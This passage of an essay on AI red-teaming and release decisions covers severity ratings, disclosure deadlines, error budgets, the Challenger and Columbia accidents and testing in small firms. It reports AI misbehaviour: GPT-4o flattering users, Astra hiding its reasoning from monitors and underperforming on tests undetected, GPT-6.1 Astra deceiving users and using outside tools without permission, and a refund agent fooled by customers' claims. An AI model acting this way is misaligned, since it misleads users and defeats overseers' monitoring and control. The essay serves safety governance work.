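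Finders also owe maintainers an honest severity rating. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers rate only some findings, so the percentages may describe different sets. Still, a label that covers nine findings in ten can't help anyone choose among them. Anthropic's ledger sensibly keeps the ratings by Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separate, so a maintainer's lower rating doesn't erase the finder's higher one, and readers can see over time how far to trust each rater.

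It's less clear how long a finder should keep a flaw private. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argues that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so a long silence no longer protects users. It also says it will supply a patch or temporary safeguard where it can, negotiate when a fix needs more time, and agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch of reports.

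The argument about rediscovery is good, but a deadline only helps users if the maintainer can meet it. A project that can fix five flaws a month and receives 20 serious ones will have 15 left when the 30 days end. Publishing those 15 would tell attackers about flaws that are still unfixed, so the promise to agree on a pace matters more than the number of days. Shorter deadlines also make an inflated rating more harmful, since the maintainer could fix a flaw that deserves "medium" before one that attackers are about to use.

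### Failures that no single patch removes

This practice works well for the parts of an AI product that are ordinary software. An engineer can change the refund agent's £200 limit or its access to the payment system, add the missing check against delivery records, and test the result. But the model's tendency to accept customers' claims is not in any line of code, and a new instruction or more training usually makes the behaviour rarer without ending it, as AISI's added sentence did with GPT-6 Astra.

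That undermines the assumption that each fix removes the whole risk. If the three findings were model failures and each fix removed only 30 per cent of the risk, B would still avoid $3.60 for each dollar spent, but C would avoid only 75 cents. The table needs another column for the share of the risk that each fix removes, which can only be measured by testing again. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking that a fix hasn't introduced new problems. Fixing a model may make it refuse honest customers, and the cost of losing them should be added to the cost of the fix.

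Counting findings is unreliable too. Twenty wordings that fool the refund agent are probably one weakness, and an engineer who blocks them one at a time will appear to have closed 20 findings while new wordings still work. It is better to group findings by likely cause and rank the remedies. Suppose five related failures each cost $30,000 a year. Blocking the known wordings costs $10,000 per failure and removes a fifth of its risk, so each dollar spent avoids 60 cents of loss. A filter that costs $40,000 and halves all five risks avoids $75,000 of loss, or almost $1.90 per dollar. If the filter also turns away customers worth $20,000 a year, its cost rises to $60,000 and each dollar avoids $1.25 of loss, still about twice as much as blocking the wordings.

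EPSS has no good equivalent for AI models yet. It depends on a large shared record of which flaws attackers have used, and on flaws staying the same from month to month. A developer can replace a model overnight, and a trick that failed on the old version may work on the new one. SSVC carries over more easily because it needs only a few facts that people can update: whether anyone is using the trick, whether a script could repeat it, what the model can reach, and who would get hurt. Given the same red team report on the same model, a bank could reasonably refuse to connect the model to customers' accounts while a games company goes ahead.

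## Whether testers should be able to stop a release

The bank in that comparison still needs someone who can enforce the refusal. Its red teamers may believe that customers' accounts are in danger while the head of online banking wants to launch on Monday. A high ranking won't delay the launch unless someone with the power to delay it agrees. Companies differ in how much of that power they give testers, and some of the most experienced software testers don't want any.

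### Testers who turn the power down

Michael Bolton, a consultant who teaches software testing, has argued for years that testers should supply information and managers should decide whether to ship. In DevelopSense's *Pressing the Green Button*, he answers a tester whose company has installed software with a green "approve" button and a red "reject" button. Approval is supposed to mean that the product is free of errors, but the tester has never met the client and works from contradictory requirements. The tester has been rejecting work over single minor faults, which annoys the developers and puts projects over budget. The tester expects colleagues to start pushing for approval and later to ask how the product got approved.

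Bolton advises testers to decline the power to stop a release, or to accept it only with a manager's title, authority and salary. A tester who has to use "approve" and "reject" buttons anyway should tell everyone what they mean. "Approve" means that the tester knows of no problem that threatens the product's value, and "reject" means that the tester sees a risk managers should hear about.

He bases this on what testers control. In another essay for DevelopSense, he recalls a 1996 course in which the testing author Cem Kaner objected to calling testers "quality assurance". Testers don't set the product's schedule, budget, staffing or scope, so they can't assure its quality. Kaner assigned that job to management, and above all to the chief executive. Bolton, a former programme manager, describes a release as a business decision that balances the product's value and its bugs against the cost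 of not releasing it, which is the *C* of the earlier examples.

Even a tester's opinion can do harm if managers rely on it too heavily. Bolton (2010), in *Testers*, quotes the tester Michel Kraaij, whose managers used to ask him whether a product was good enough to go live. He gave them a personal view, without knowing the whole context or having tested every situation, and they treated it as fact. Making testers responsible for quality can also alienate developers. James Bach, another well-known tester, was at first delighted to be the guardian of quality at Apple, but later decided that the role insulted the developers by implying that only testers cared, and that insulted people stop cooperating.

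The case for letting testers stop a release starts from the manager's incentives. A product manager who misses an announced launch date suffers a visible loss, while the harm from a flaw may never happen, or may happen after the manager has changed jobs. This makes a warning two days before launch easy to set aside. If the tester can hold the release, the manager has to deal with the finding first. Bolton's advice that testers assume their colleagues care about quality as much as they do is good in a healthy team, but it doesn't help a tester who has followed up on a year of findings and learned that nobody weighed any of them.

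Opponents can answer that developers may check their own work less if they expect a gatekeeper to catch their mistakes. This risk is real, but smaller when developers have to fix those mistakes themselves.

Bolton's argument is strong against giving testers the final decision, because whoever decides needs to know the cost of delay, but it is much weaker against letting them impose a temporary hold. The tester with the two buttons was already doing something close to this, sending a list of concerns with each rejection and telling project managers that they could override the rejection at any time.

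### Google's error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, describes how the company uses an error budget to avoid much of the argument over individual launches. Google's site reliability engineers keep services running, so they have a reason to resist changes, while its developers want to release changes quickly. A product manager sets a reliability target for a service, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Developers may keep releasing changes until they use up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability.

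Suppose the target is for the service to work 99.9 per cent of the time over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 43.2 minutes of failure. If a faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes on the fifth day, 13.2 minutes remain for the rest of the month. Another fault lasting 20 minutes would exceed the budget and stop further releases. The developers therefore have their own reason to test the next release more thoroughly, or to send it to a few users first so that a fault does less damage. With a target of 99.99 per cent, the whole budget would have been only 4.3 minutes.

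The product manager weighs the trade-off when choosing an availability target of 99.9 per cent over 99.99, perhaps months before anyone is arguing over a particular launch. After that, an engineer gains nothing by describing an outage as a catastrophe, because the monitor counts minutes of downtime. People still need to decide when the rule is unclear. The sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs from the release freeze, and sends disagreements about the calculation to the chief technology officer.

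The online shop could run its refund agent this way, with a budget of £10,000 a month for false refunds, and go back to approving refunds by hand once losses pass that amount. But the fraud department may take weeks to recognise a false claim, whereas a monitor detects an outage almost at once. An error budget also allows some real failures to happen, so it is unsuitable for irreversible harms such as the theft of model weights.

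A company can set limits on test results instead, for example that no more than 2 per cent of hostile conversations may succeed. Such a limit works before release, but it is easier to get round than a monitor. A manager may replace the test with an easier one. Developers may also train the model on the test, so the red team needs fresh attacks here too.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

Even with a fixed limit, people can disagree about a release if there is too little evidence to show whether the system is over the limit. Suppose the limit is a 2 per cent failure rate and testers see one failure in 20 runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so the result can't prove that the system is over or under the limit. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The company releases the system if testers have to prove that it is unsafe, and waits if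 developers have to prove that it is safe.

That rule changed on the evening of 27 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for much colder weather than at any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to seal. They had seen the worst O-ring damage after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). But they had also seen damage after a warm launch, and they had no flight data for temperatures near freezing.

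NASA's managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, Thiokol recommended the launch, and seven astronauts died.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, published its report in June 1986. Lund had told the commission that Thiokol was used to showing that it was ready to fly, but that evening had to prove that it wasn't, and couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, described the same reversal. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had gone against its engineers to accommodate a major customer, and that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation.

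Lund could estimate *p*, but a colleague asked him to consider the customer as well. The officials above him, whose job was to weigh the risk against the schedule, received only his conclusion. If he had given them his engineering judgment alone, they could still have decided to launch, but they would have known the risk they were accepting.

Requiring proof of safety can also hold back systems that are safe enough. Developers need about 150 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 2 per cent. A system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, a quarter of that limit, would fail the test more than half the time. The company would then have to pay for a larger test or delay the release. This is justified when the harm is irreversible, but often isn't when an engineer can undo the harm the same afternoon.

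### Columbia and an authority with no schedule to meet

In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the damage. Managers didn't pursue the requests, partly because nobody could show the pictures were necessary and partly because foam had come off on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, observed that engineers had once again needed to prove a situation was unsafe.

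The board partly blamed how NASA had divided the work. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical standards, including exceptions to those standards. A manager who controls all three can relax a standard to meet a deadline, and each exception may look reasonable by itself. The programme had accumulated more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and over a third of them had gone unreviewed for the previous ten years. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety organisation, but NASA's safety staff were still funded by the programmes they checked.

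The board therefore recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the standards, alone grant exceptions to them, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This goes well beyond a one-sided report, because people who consider only the risk would also have the power to refuse.

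An authority that doesn't pay for the safety measures it requires might be expected to require too many. Written standards reduce that risk, because the authority has to say which standard a part fails to meet and can't simply ask for more safety each time. But the authority also writes the standards, so it could still make them too strict.

NASA created a technical authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in 2005, and later divided the role among engineering, safety and health. It pays the officials in these roles separately from the programmes they oversee. They must agree before a programme accepts a significant safety risk, and disagreements go up the chain of command, to the head of the agency if necessary.

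The arrangement was tested in June 2006. At the review before Discovery's next flight, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that NASA might lose the shuttle to damage but not the crew, who could shelter in the space station, and that more delay would leave less time for the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his reasoning about the crew and didn't appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

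One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But this time the person weighing the schedule had heard the full objection, and everyone knew the decision was his.

### GPT-4o and testers who felt uneasy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

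OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision, without naming who made it. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI didn't quantify the harm, but for several days a very large number of people had used a model that encouraged their bad ideas.

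The testers were right that something was wrong, but they hadn't turned their impression into a finding that anyone could compare with a user trial. A hold of two or three days would have given them time to look for examples. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If every second update makes them uneasy, unease alone is a poor reason to stop one. OpenAI could measure this by comparing testers' notes on past updates with what happened afterwards.

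The company changed its rules without waiting for such a comparison. It said that its safety review would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a qualitative judgement and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some models early. These changes allowed reviewers to act on what testers tell them, but did not give any individual tester the power to stop a release.

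### GPT-6 Astra, slowed and then released

By August 2026 OpenAI was acting on much less certain evidence of danger. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level, so OpenAI had set the limit before anyone tested this model, as a product manager does with an error budget. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to proceed.

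Further tests gave stronger evidence. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. A few such successes are enough to meet a threshold based on what a model can do.

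OpenAI hasn't said which person or committee made each decision. Under its rules, an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the slowdown in public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, arguing that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused. If he's right, the researchers had some power over the release that isn't written into any framework, although only those who can afford to resign have it.

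How much money this cost is unknown, but some of the delays are public. OpenAI had already stopped certain training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that didn't involve Astra. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Outsiders can't tell how late the model was because OpenAI had never published a launch date.

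The release came with limits. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all of the model's work with outside tools, at "significant compute cost".

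According to Astra's system card, OpenAI now also requires new versions of the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and a monitoring system alerts people who can halt a task in progress. Halting one task causes little disruption, so a company can safely give that power to whoever is on duty.

OpenAI released Astra even though it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI published these findings and pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from tests, which are harder to trust when a model can hide that it is underperforming.

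### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before launch

Twenty-five days later OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But internal testers found it worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

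The faults make each other worse. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the user can often repair the damage if the agent discloses what it did, but may never learn about the damage if the agent conceals it.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. Neither account establishes whether Jain's team stopped the release or persuaded someone else to stop it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but called for a way to determine how such decisions are made.

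OpenAI's information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, as Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted. He still found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But all brakes sometimes fail, and safety standards exist to make that rare enough. Without knowing how likely harm was and what standard the model had to meet, outsiders can't tell whether the test results crossed an agreed limit or executives made a fresh judgement. They also can't tell why worse results on deception stopped this model when worse results on monitoring hadn't stopped the last one.

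The decision caused OpenAI some immediate problems. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that users threatened to switch to Anthropic. He thinks that OpenAI decided correctly, and that no private company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI kept the base model for later versions, so it didn't lose all the work. It had planned to launch the cancelled model in October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 took the cancelled model's place, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

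Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the GPT-6.1 testers had results for particular behaviours and an earlier model to compare them with. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also listed deception among the possible grounds for blocking a launch. There is no public evidence that this 2025 rule decided the matter in 2026, but it would have made the objection easier to raise.

### Four powers compared

A company can let testers report their findings, recommend a decision, hold a release until a superior overrules them in writing, or veto it. Each power gives testers different incentives to exaggerate or understate their findings.

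| Testers' power | What a manager must do to release anyway | Incentive to exaggerate | Incentive to soften |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Nothing | Strong if managers ignore calm reports | Weak, because the report stops nothing |
| Recommend | Disregard the advice | Strong if testers take the blame only for missed flaws | Moderate, because rejected advice embarrasses both sides |
| Hold until overruled in writing | Get a named superior to sign | Weaker, because a superior examines the finding | Moderate, because managers would rather avoid the hold |
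| Veto | Change the tester's mind, or the tester | Weak, because the tester needn't persuade anyone | Strong, because all the pressure falls on the tester |

A tester who can only report findings can influence a release only through the wording of the report. If a plain description gets no response, the tester is likely to make the next one more dramatic. The advantage of this arrangement is that managers have little reason to pressure the tester, so a company that already weighs its findings well can limit testers to this role.

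When testers recommend whether to release a system, they are biased towards delay if their employer blames them only for missed flaws. The employer can reduce this bias by also recording the recommended delays that appear to have been unnecessary.

Blame distorts a veto even more. Suppose a tester would find it 500 times worse to be blamed for a disaster than for a needless delay. That tester would veto any release with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of serious harm. In the earlier example of ten "critical" reports, the company's threshold was 1.5 per cent and the milder cases each had a 0.5 per cent chance of serious harm, so the tester would block all ten without having to exaggerate anything. This would cost $30 million, compared with $12 million for delaying only the dangerous one.

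Managers who face a veto will look for ways around it. They can pressure the tester to call a failure minor, limit what the tester is allowed to examine, or appoint somebody more agreeable next year. Che and Kartik's result about advisers suggests that a tester with a veto may also search less thoroughly, because they no longer have to persuade anyone.

If an executive can overrule a tester's hold on a release, managers have an easier option than bullying the tester. They can appeal to the executive, who understands the consequences of a delay and must read the finding before signing an override. The tester can describe the flaw plainly, because that is enough to stop the release temporarily, and exaggerating may embarrass the tester in front of the executive.

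A short hold is affordable. In the same example, a full delay costs $3 million. If that delay lasts 30 days, each day costs $100,000 per release, so holding all ten releases for one day costs $1 million. If that day is enough for the executive to identify the dangerous release, the total comes to about $13 million, against $19 million for shipping everything. If the executive learns nothing and approves all ten, the company has spent the $1 million for nothing.

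Signing off on a release that testers have held has to take the executive some effort. NASA's thousands of waivers show what can happen when exceptions become routine, so the executive should give a reason and set an expiry date, after which somebody has to review the decision. But if every overruling needed a board meeting, managers would go back to pressuring testers not to hold releases. Testers also need pay and promotion that don't depend on the product manager whose launch they are holding, which is why the Columbia board cared so much about the source of funding.

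Such a rule would have required someone at OpenAI in April 2025 to write that expert testers thought the model felt off and that the company was releasing it because trial users liked it. Whoever signed this might well have asked what the testers meant by "off".

A veto is easiest to defend when the harm would be irreversible and fall mainly on people outside the company. Even then, a body like the technical authority that the Columbia board proposed should hold the veto, rather than the tester who found the flaw, so that the people who search for failures are free to report the worst they find.

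## How to combine testing and cost-weighing in a small organisation

A company of seven people has no technical authority that could hold a veto. It may have one person who tests the product between other tasks, and that person often knows how much money the company has. In the comment that framed this dispute, testers in small organisations were expected to do some of the cost-weighing themselves. But size may only be a proxy for other factors, such as whether someone competent will make the decision, how large and reversible the harm is, and whether the tester knows what a fix would cost.

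### Four companies

Imagine four companies whose testers have each found a serious flaw.

| Company | Who weighs the finding | Worst harm | What the tester knows about costs | What the tester should hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking chatbot for hairdressers, 8 staff | A founder who reads every report and knows the accounts | A day of lost bookings | Nearly everything | Findings, with costs if that saves time |
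| AI tool for designing viruses that carry gene therapies, 8 staff | An equally capable founder | A dangerous design in the wrong hands | Nearly everything | Findings without costs, to an outsider as well as the founder |
| Retailer, 50,000 staff | A committee that notes reports and moves on | A month of false refunds | Very little | Findings and whatever cost figures the tester can collect, sent to a named manager |
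| Bank, 50,000 staff | A named executive with a budget and time to read | A month of false payments | Very little | Findings only |

Whether a tester should weigh the costs depends more on whether a competent decision-maker can do it than on the organisation's headcount. The retailer and the bank are the same size, but the retailer's tester has to do some of the weighing because nobody else will. The bank's tester can leave it to the executive, just as the chatbot's tester can leave it to the founder, although the bank has more than 6,000 times as many staff as the founder's company. Knowing the costs makes a tester better at weighing them, but doesn't determine whether the tester should do it. The retailer's tester has to weigh them despite knowing little about them, and so has to ask.

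NASA had the retailer's problem before the Columbia accident, when it left waivers unreviewed. Assigning roles on paper may even hide the problem. Starling Insights' *Why the Three Lines Model Solves the Wrong Problem* (2026) reports the risk expert Richard Anderson's warning that clearly defined responsibilities can give organisations false comfort.

Size does matter for the virus-design company, but in the opposite direction from the comment. Suppose the company owns $3 million and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that its tool causes $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $30,000. A $200,000 safeguard that removed the risk would not be worth buying for the company, even though it would greatly benefit everyone else. A company with $10 billion might have to pay for all the damage, so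 it has a stronger reason to buy the safeguard. A small firm whose product could do great harm therefore has more need than a large one for outsiders to weigh the costs.

Invented cases can't show how often small companies lack a separate decision-maker. Small companies probably lack one more often than large companies do, which would make the comment a fair rule of thumb for ordinary products.

### Testing at a seven-person company

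*'Good' Organisational Reasons for 'Bad' Software Testing*, by Martin, Rooksby and colleagues, describes how a small company did this work. The researchers spent 30 days between July 2005 and April 2006 at a firm they call W1REsys, which sold a tool for writing applications for mobile phones and pocket computers. Four of its seven full-time staff were programmers, who tested their own work. The researchers took notes, made audio and video recordings, and interviewed people as they worked. They began without a hypothesis because they wanted to see how testing happened in practice.

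By textbook standards, much of the company's testing looked bad. The programmers had automated tests for individual pieces of code, but not for every piece. They tested the assembled product from a whiteboard list of features, with no instructions for testing each one and no criteria for a pass. They decided these as they went along, in whatever time remained before the release. Many of the tests aimed to show that a feature worked, and the company later reused them as customer demonstrations.

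One new feature let applications fetch data from other companies' online services. No customer had specified it, so a programmer called Paul tested it on free services from two providers. He got it working on a phone late on a Friday afternoon, when the testing period was almost over.

Martin and colleagues found sensible reasons for all this. The company's priority was survival. Its customer relationship manager, Gordon, brought back customers' loose ideas instead of firm requirements, so nobody could write exact pass criteria in advance. Emergency repairs for major customers took time from testing, and the company also set release dates around those customers' needs. It had to attract new customers too, so a good demonstration was valuable. Paul thought it might be six months before anyone used the online services, so a long search for faults in them could easily have been wasted.

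The team took more care over the part that sends messages to phones, which had once caused customers to ring Gordon at six in the morning. They spent three months rebuilding it, including three weeks of testing. In one test, 15 of 10,000 simulated connections failed. A programmer called Dale pointed out that the fault was only in the test equipment. Soon afterwards, a single failed message stopped the whole message queue because the program couldn't handle it. The team changed the program to move failed messages to the back of the queue, and then found and fixed another fault in the order of delivery.

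Dale's explanation was reasonable but also convenient for someone who wanted to finish the product. If the team had stopped there, they might have counted 9,985 connections out of 10,000 as a pass.

The study supports the comment's description of small organisations. The W1REsys programmers weighed costs and had good information for doing so. In a conversation about the message problem seven months before the rebuild, they estimated the load from the number of users, Gordon asked what a missing component would cost, and Paul answered that writing one wouldn't be hard. They didn't have to send a report to another department. But they were discussing the cost while they were still working out how serious the problem was.

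It is harder to say whether they weighed the costs well, because Martin and colleagues didn't measure how many faults reached customers or compare W1REsys with a company that tested more. The researchers believe most small software companies share its pressures, but they studied only one. A failure at W1REsys also meant only late messages and an annoyed customer, but the same informality would be reckless at the virus-design company.

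### What customers don't ask for

The W1REsys tests that the researchers describe all started from something a customer might want to do. *The Role of Testers in XP* (Kaner, 2003) explains why this approach leaves out security. XP, or extreme programming, is a method for small teams that release often and take their requirements from "stories" about a customer's needs. Security doesn't fit into a story, because the team can never finish a request for "good security" and the customer usually can't say what it should include. An AI red team mostly looks for behaviour that no honest customer would request, so a small team has to give somebody that job explicitly.

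Kaner lists the candidates: a programmer, a tester who reports to the programmers' manager or to the customer's, the customer, a consultant, or nobody. He doesn't choose among them, because the answer depends on who has the skill and who could supervise the work. But he doubts that a team should rely heavily on hired specialists.

Kaner also considers the time lost by keeping testers separate. A bug that passes from a tester to a manager to a programmer and back can easily take four hours of people's time, and 16 or more in a bureaucratic company. A programmer who notices the same mistake straight after making it may need only a few minutes. At four hours each, 300 bugs would take 1,200 hours, or thirty weeks of one person's time, which a company of seven can hardly spare. Kaner therefore lists an independent test group among the old practices that agile teams should avoid repeating. He calls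 the idea that testers can block a release "absurd", and Bolton more or less agrees.

Having programmers test their own work saves independent testers time on mistakes that programmers can recognise. Programmers are much less likely to catch a trick that never occurred to them, such as telling the refund agent that staff have already promised the money. A small company can leave the ordinary bugs to its programmers and use its few hours of independent testing to look for what they would miss.

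### What the rules allow

Internal auditors have long had to deal with people who hold two roles. Their professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), publishes the Three Lines Model, which divides an organisation's work on risk into three kinds of role. Managers run the business and own its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement and answer to the board. Under the 2024 update, one person may both manage a risk and act as the specialist who challenges how it is managed. Auditors have less freedom, because if they have recently been responsible for an activity, the board has to get independent assurance about it from a qualified third party.

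Under these rules, the engineer who built the refund agent may also attack it and recommend a fix, but the shop can't tell a customer or an investor that somebody independent has checked the agent.

The IIA replaced this version on 8 July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* says the new version reaffirms that safeguards must be in place when a head of audit takes on specialist risk duties. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) had asked the IIA not to present such overlaps as the default, partly because they can leave people reviewing their own work. Protecht, which sells risk software, finds the core model unchanged in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) and warns that safeguards don't remove every concern about self-review.

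The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to auditors' independence from sharing duties with risk specialists. This is weak evidence, because people who review their own work are badly placed to notice what they have missed. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, Marks asks what decision the Three Lines model would change at all. It could at least change whether a small company pays for an outside check.

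The European Union's rules for powerful AI models cover organisation size in more detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can adopt to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, but some of those could be small.

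The code lets smaller companies combine roles. A large company should have a board committee oversee the risks, while a small one may rely mainly on one board member. In a large company, the executive who monitors the risk work must not also run research or product development. A small company need only give the monitoring task to at least one executive, and the code doesn't repeat the ban, so the head of research could apparently take it on. Small companies may also write less detailed reports and ask the EU's AI Office for help with external testing.

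Under the code, a developer of any size has to define in advance which risks are acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risks are higher. It also needs independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that already qualifies as a safe reference, or an early search for evaluators fails. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. If the search fails, the developer must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty. The code adapts the division of labour to the company's size but keeps the same limit on acceptable risk, which seems right for the virus-design company too.

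### A procedure for one person

Someone who has to do both jobs can separate them in time. The tester and the founder should agree on the number of testing days before work starts, because late projects tend to lose them. Kelly (2011), in *Integrating Testers Into An Agile Team*, describes managers who cut testing to protect a release date, regret it afterwards, and do the same on the next project. The tester then takes four steps:

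1. Finish the findings and date them before discussing the cost of any fix. They include the log of attempts and the estimates of likelihood and severity. The tester sends a copy to the founder and one other person, and makes any later change as a dated correction that gives the new evidence.
2. Write the recommendation as a separate document. It sets out what each remedy costs, how much risk it would leave, and what the tester would do, using the estimates from the findings unchanged.
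3. Ask an outsider to challenge both documents. This could be an engineer from another company who gains nothing from the launch. The outsider reads the findings with the tester's probabilities covered up, writes down their own, and only then sees the tester's figures and the recommendation. They should also ask which attacks the tester didn't try.
4. Get a named founder to sign the risk acceptance, with a reason and a review date. If that founder did the testing, somebody else with the power to refuse has to sign, such as a board member.

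The tester in a small company can't forget that money is short, and this can affect their estimates. If each estimate is recorded with its date, the tester has to give a reason for changing it. Otherwise, 5 per cent can turn into 2 per cent during a conversation about the price of the fix, and a week later nobody will remember that it changed.

### Findings A, B and C on a budget of $50,000

Suppose the company with findings A, B and C has eight staff and $50,000 to spend on fixes this year. On Monday the tester dates the findings, including the estimate of 0.1 per cent a year for A. On Wednesday the tester adds the costs. Fixing B and C would cost $45,000 and avoid an expected loss of $160,000 a year, so the tester recommends fixing both. Fixing A would cost $100,000, twice the budget.

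The outsider broadly agrees about B and C but puts A at 1 per cent, having seen a similar failure elsewhere. Even at that figure, the full fix for A would only break even in the first year, so the company should fix B and C either way. The disagreement affects only what the company does about A with the remaining $5,000.

A depends on a feature that some customers don't use, and an engineer suggests switching it off for all of them. This costs $4,000 and removes 60 per cent of the risk. In the first year it avoids $6,000 of expected loss by the tester's estimate and $60,000 by the outsider's, so it is worth doing by either estimate. The yearly chance of a $10 million loss falls to between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 250.

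The founder can then sign a statement that gives this range, the $100,000 cost of the full fix and the $1,000 the company has left, along with a promise to look again in six months or when the company next raises money. Before signing, the founder should ask who would bear a $10 million loss if the company couldn't pay. If its customers would, the company should tell them about the risk. If A could kill someone, the company should switch the feature off for everyone until it can afford the fix.

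### Where the procedure fails

The procedure is untested, and dating the findings protects only those that the tester makes. A tester who knows that the company could never afford a $100,000 repair may not look for flaws that would need one, and the documents won't show this. An outsider who asks about missing attacks may notice some of the gaps, but can't do much in half a day with a log that the tester wrote, and may also be a friend of the founder.

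An honest founder of the virus-design company could follow all four steps and still accept a risk that is small for the company and enormous for everyone else, because signing doesn't give the founder a reason to care about strangers. Someone who owns no shares in the company has to be able to refuse that risk.

In a company of one or two people, the person who wrote the code may also test it, run the business and sign off. The four documents are then little more than private notes, but if they are dated, their author can later compare the estimates with what happened.

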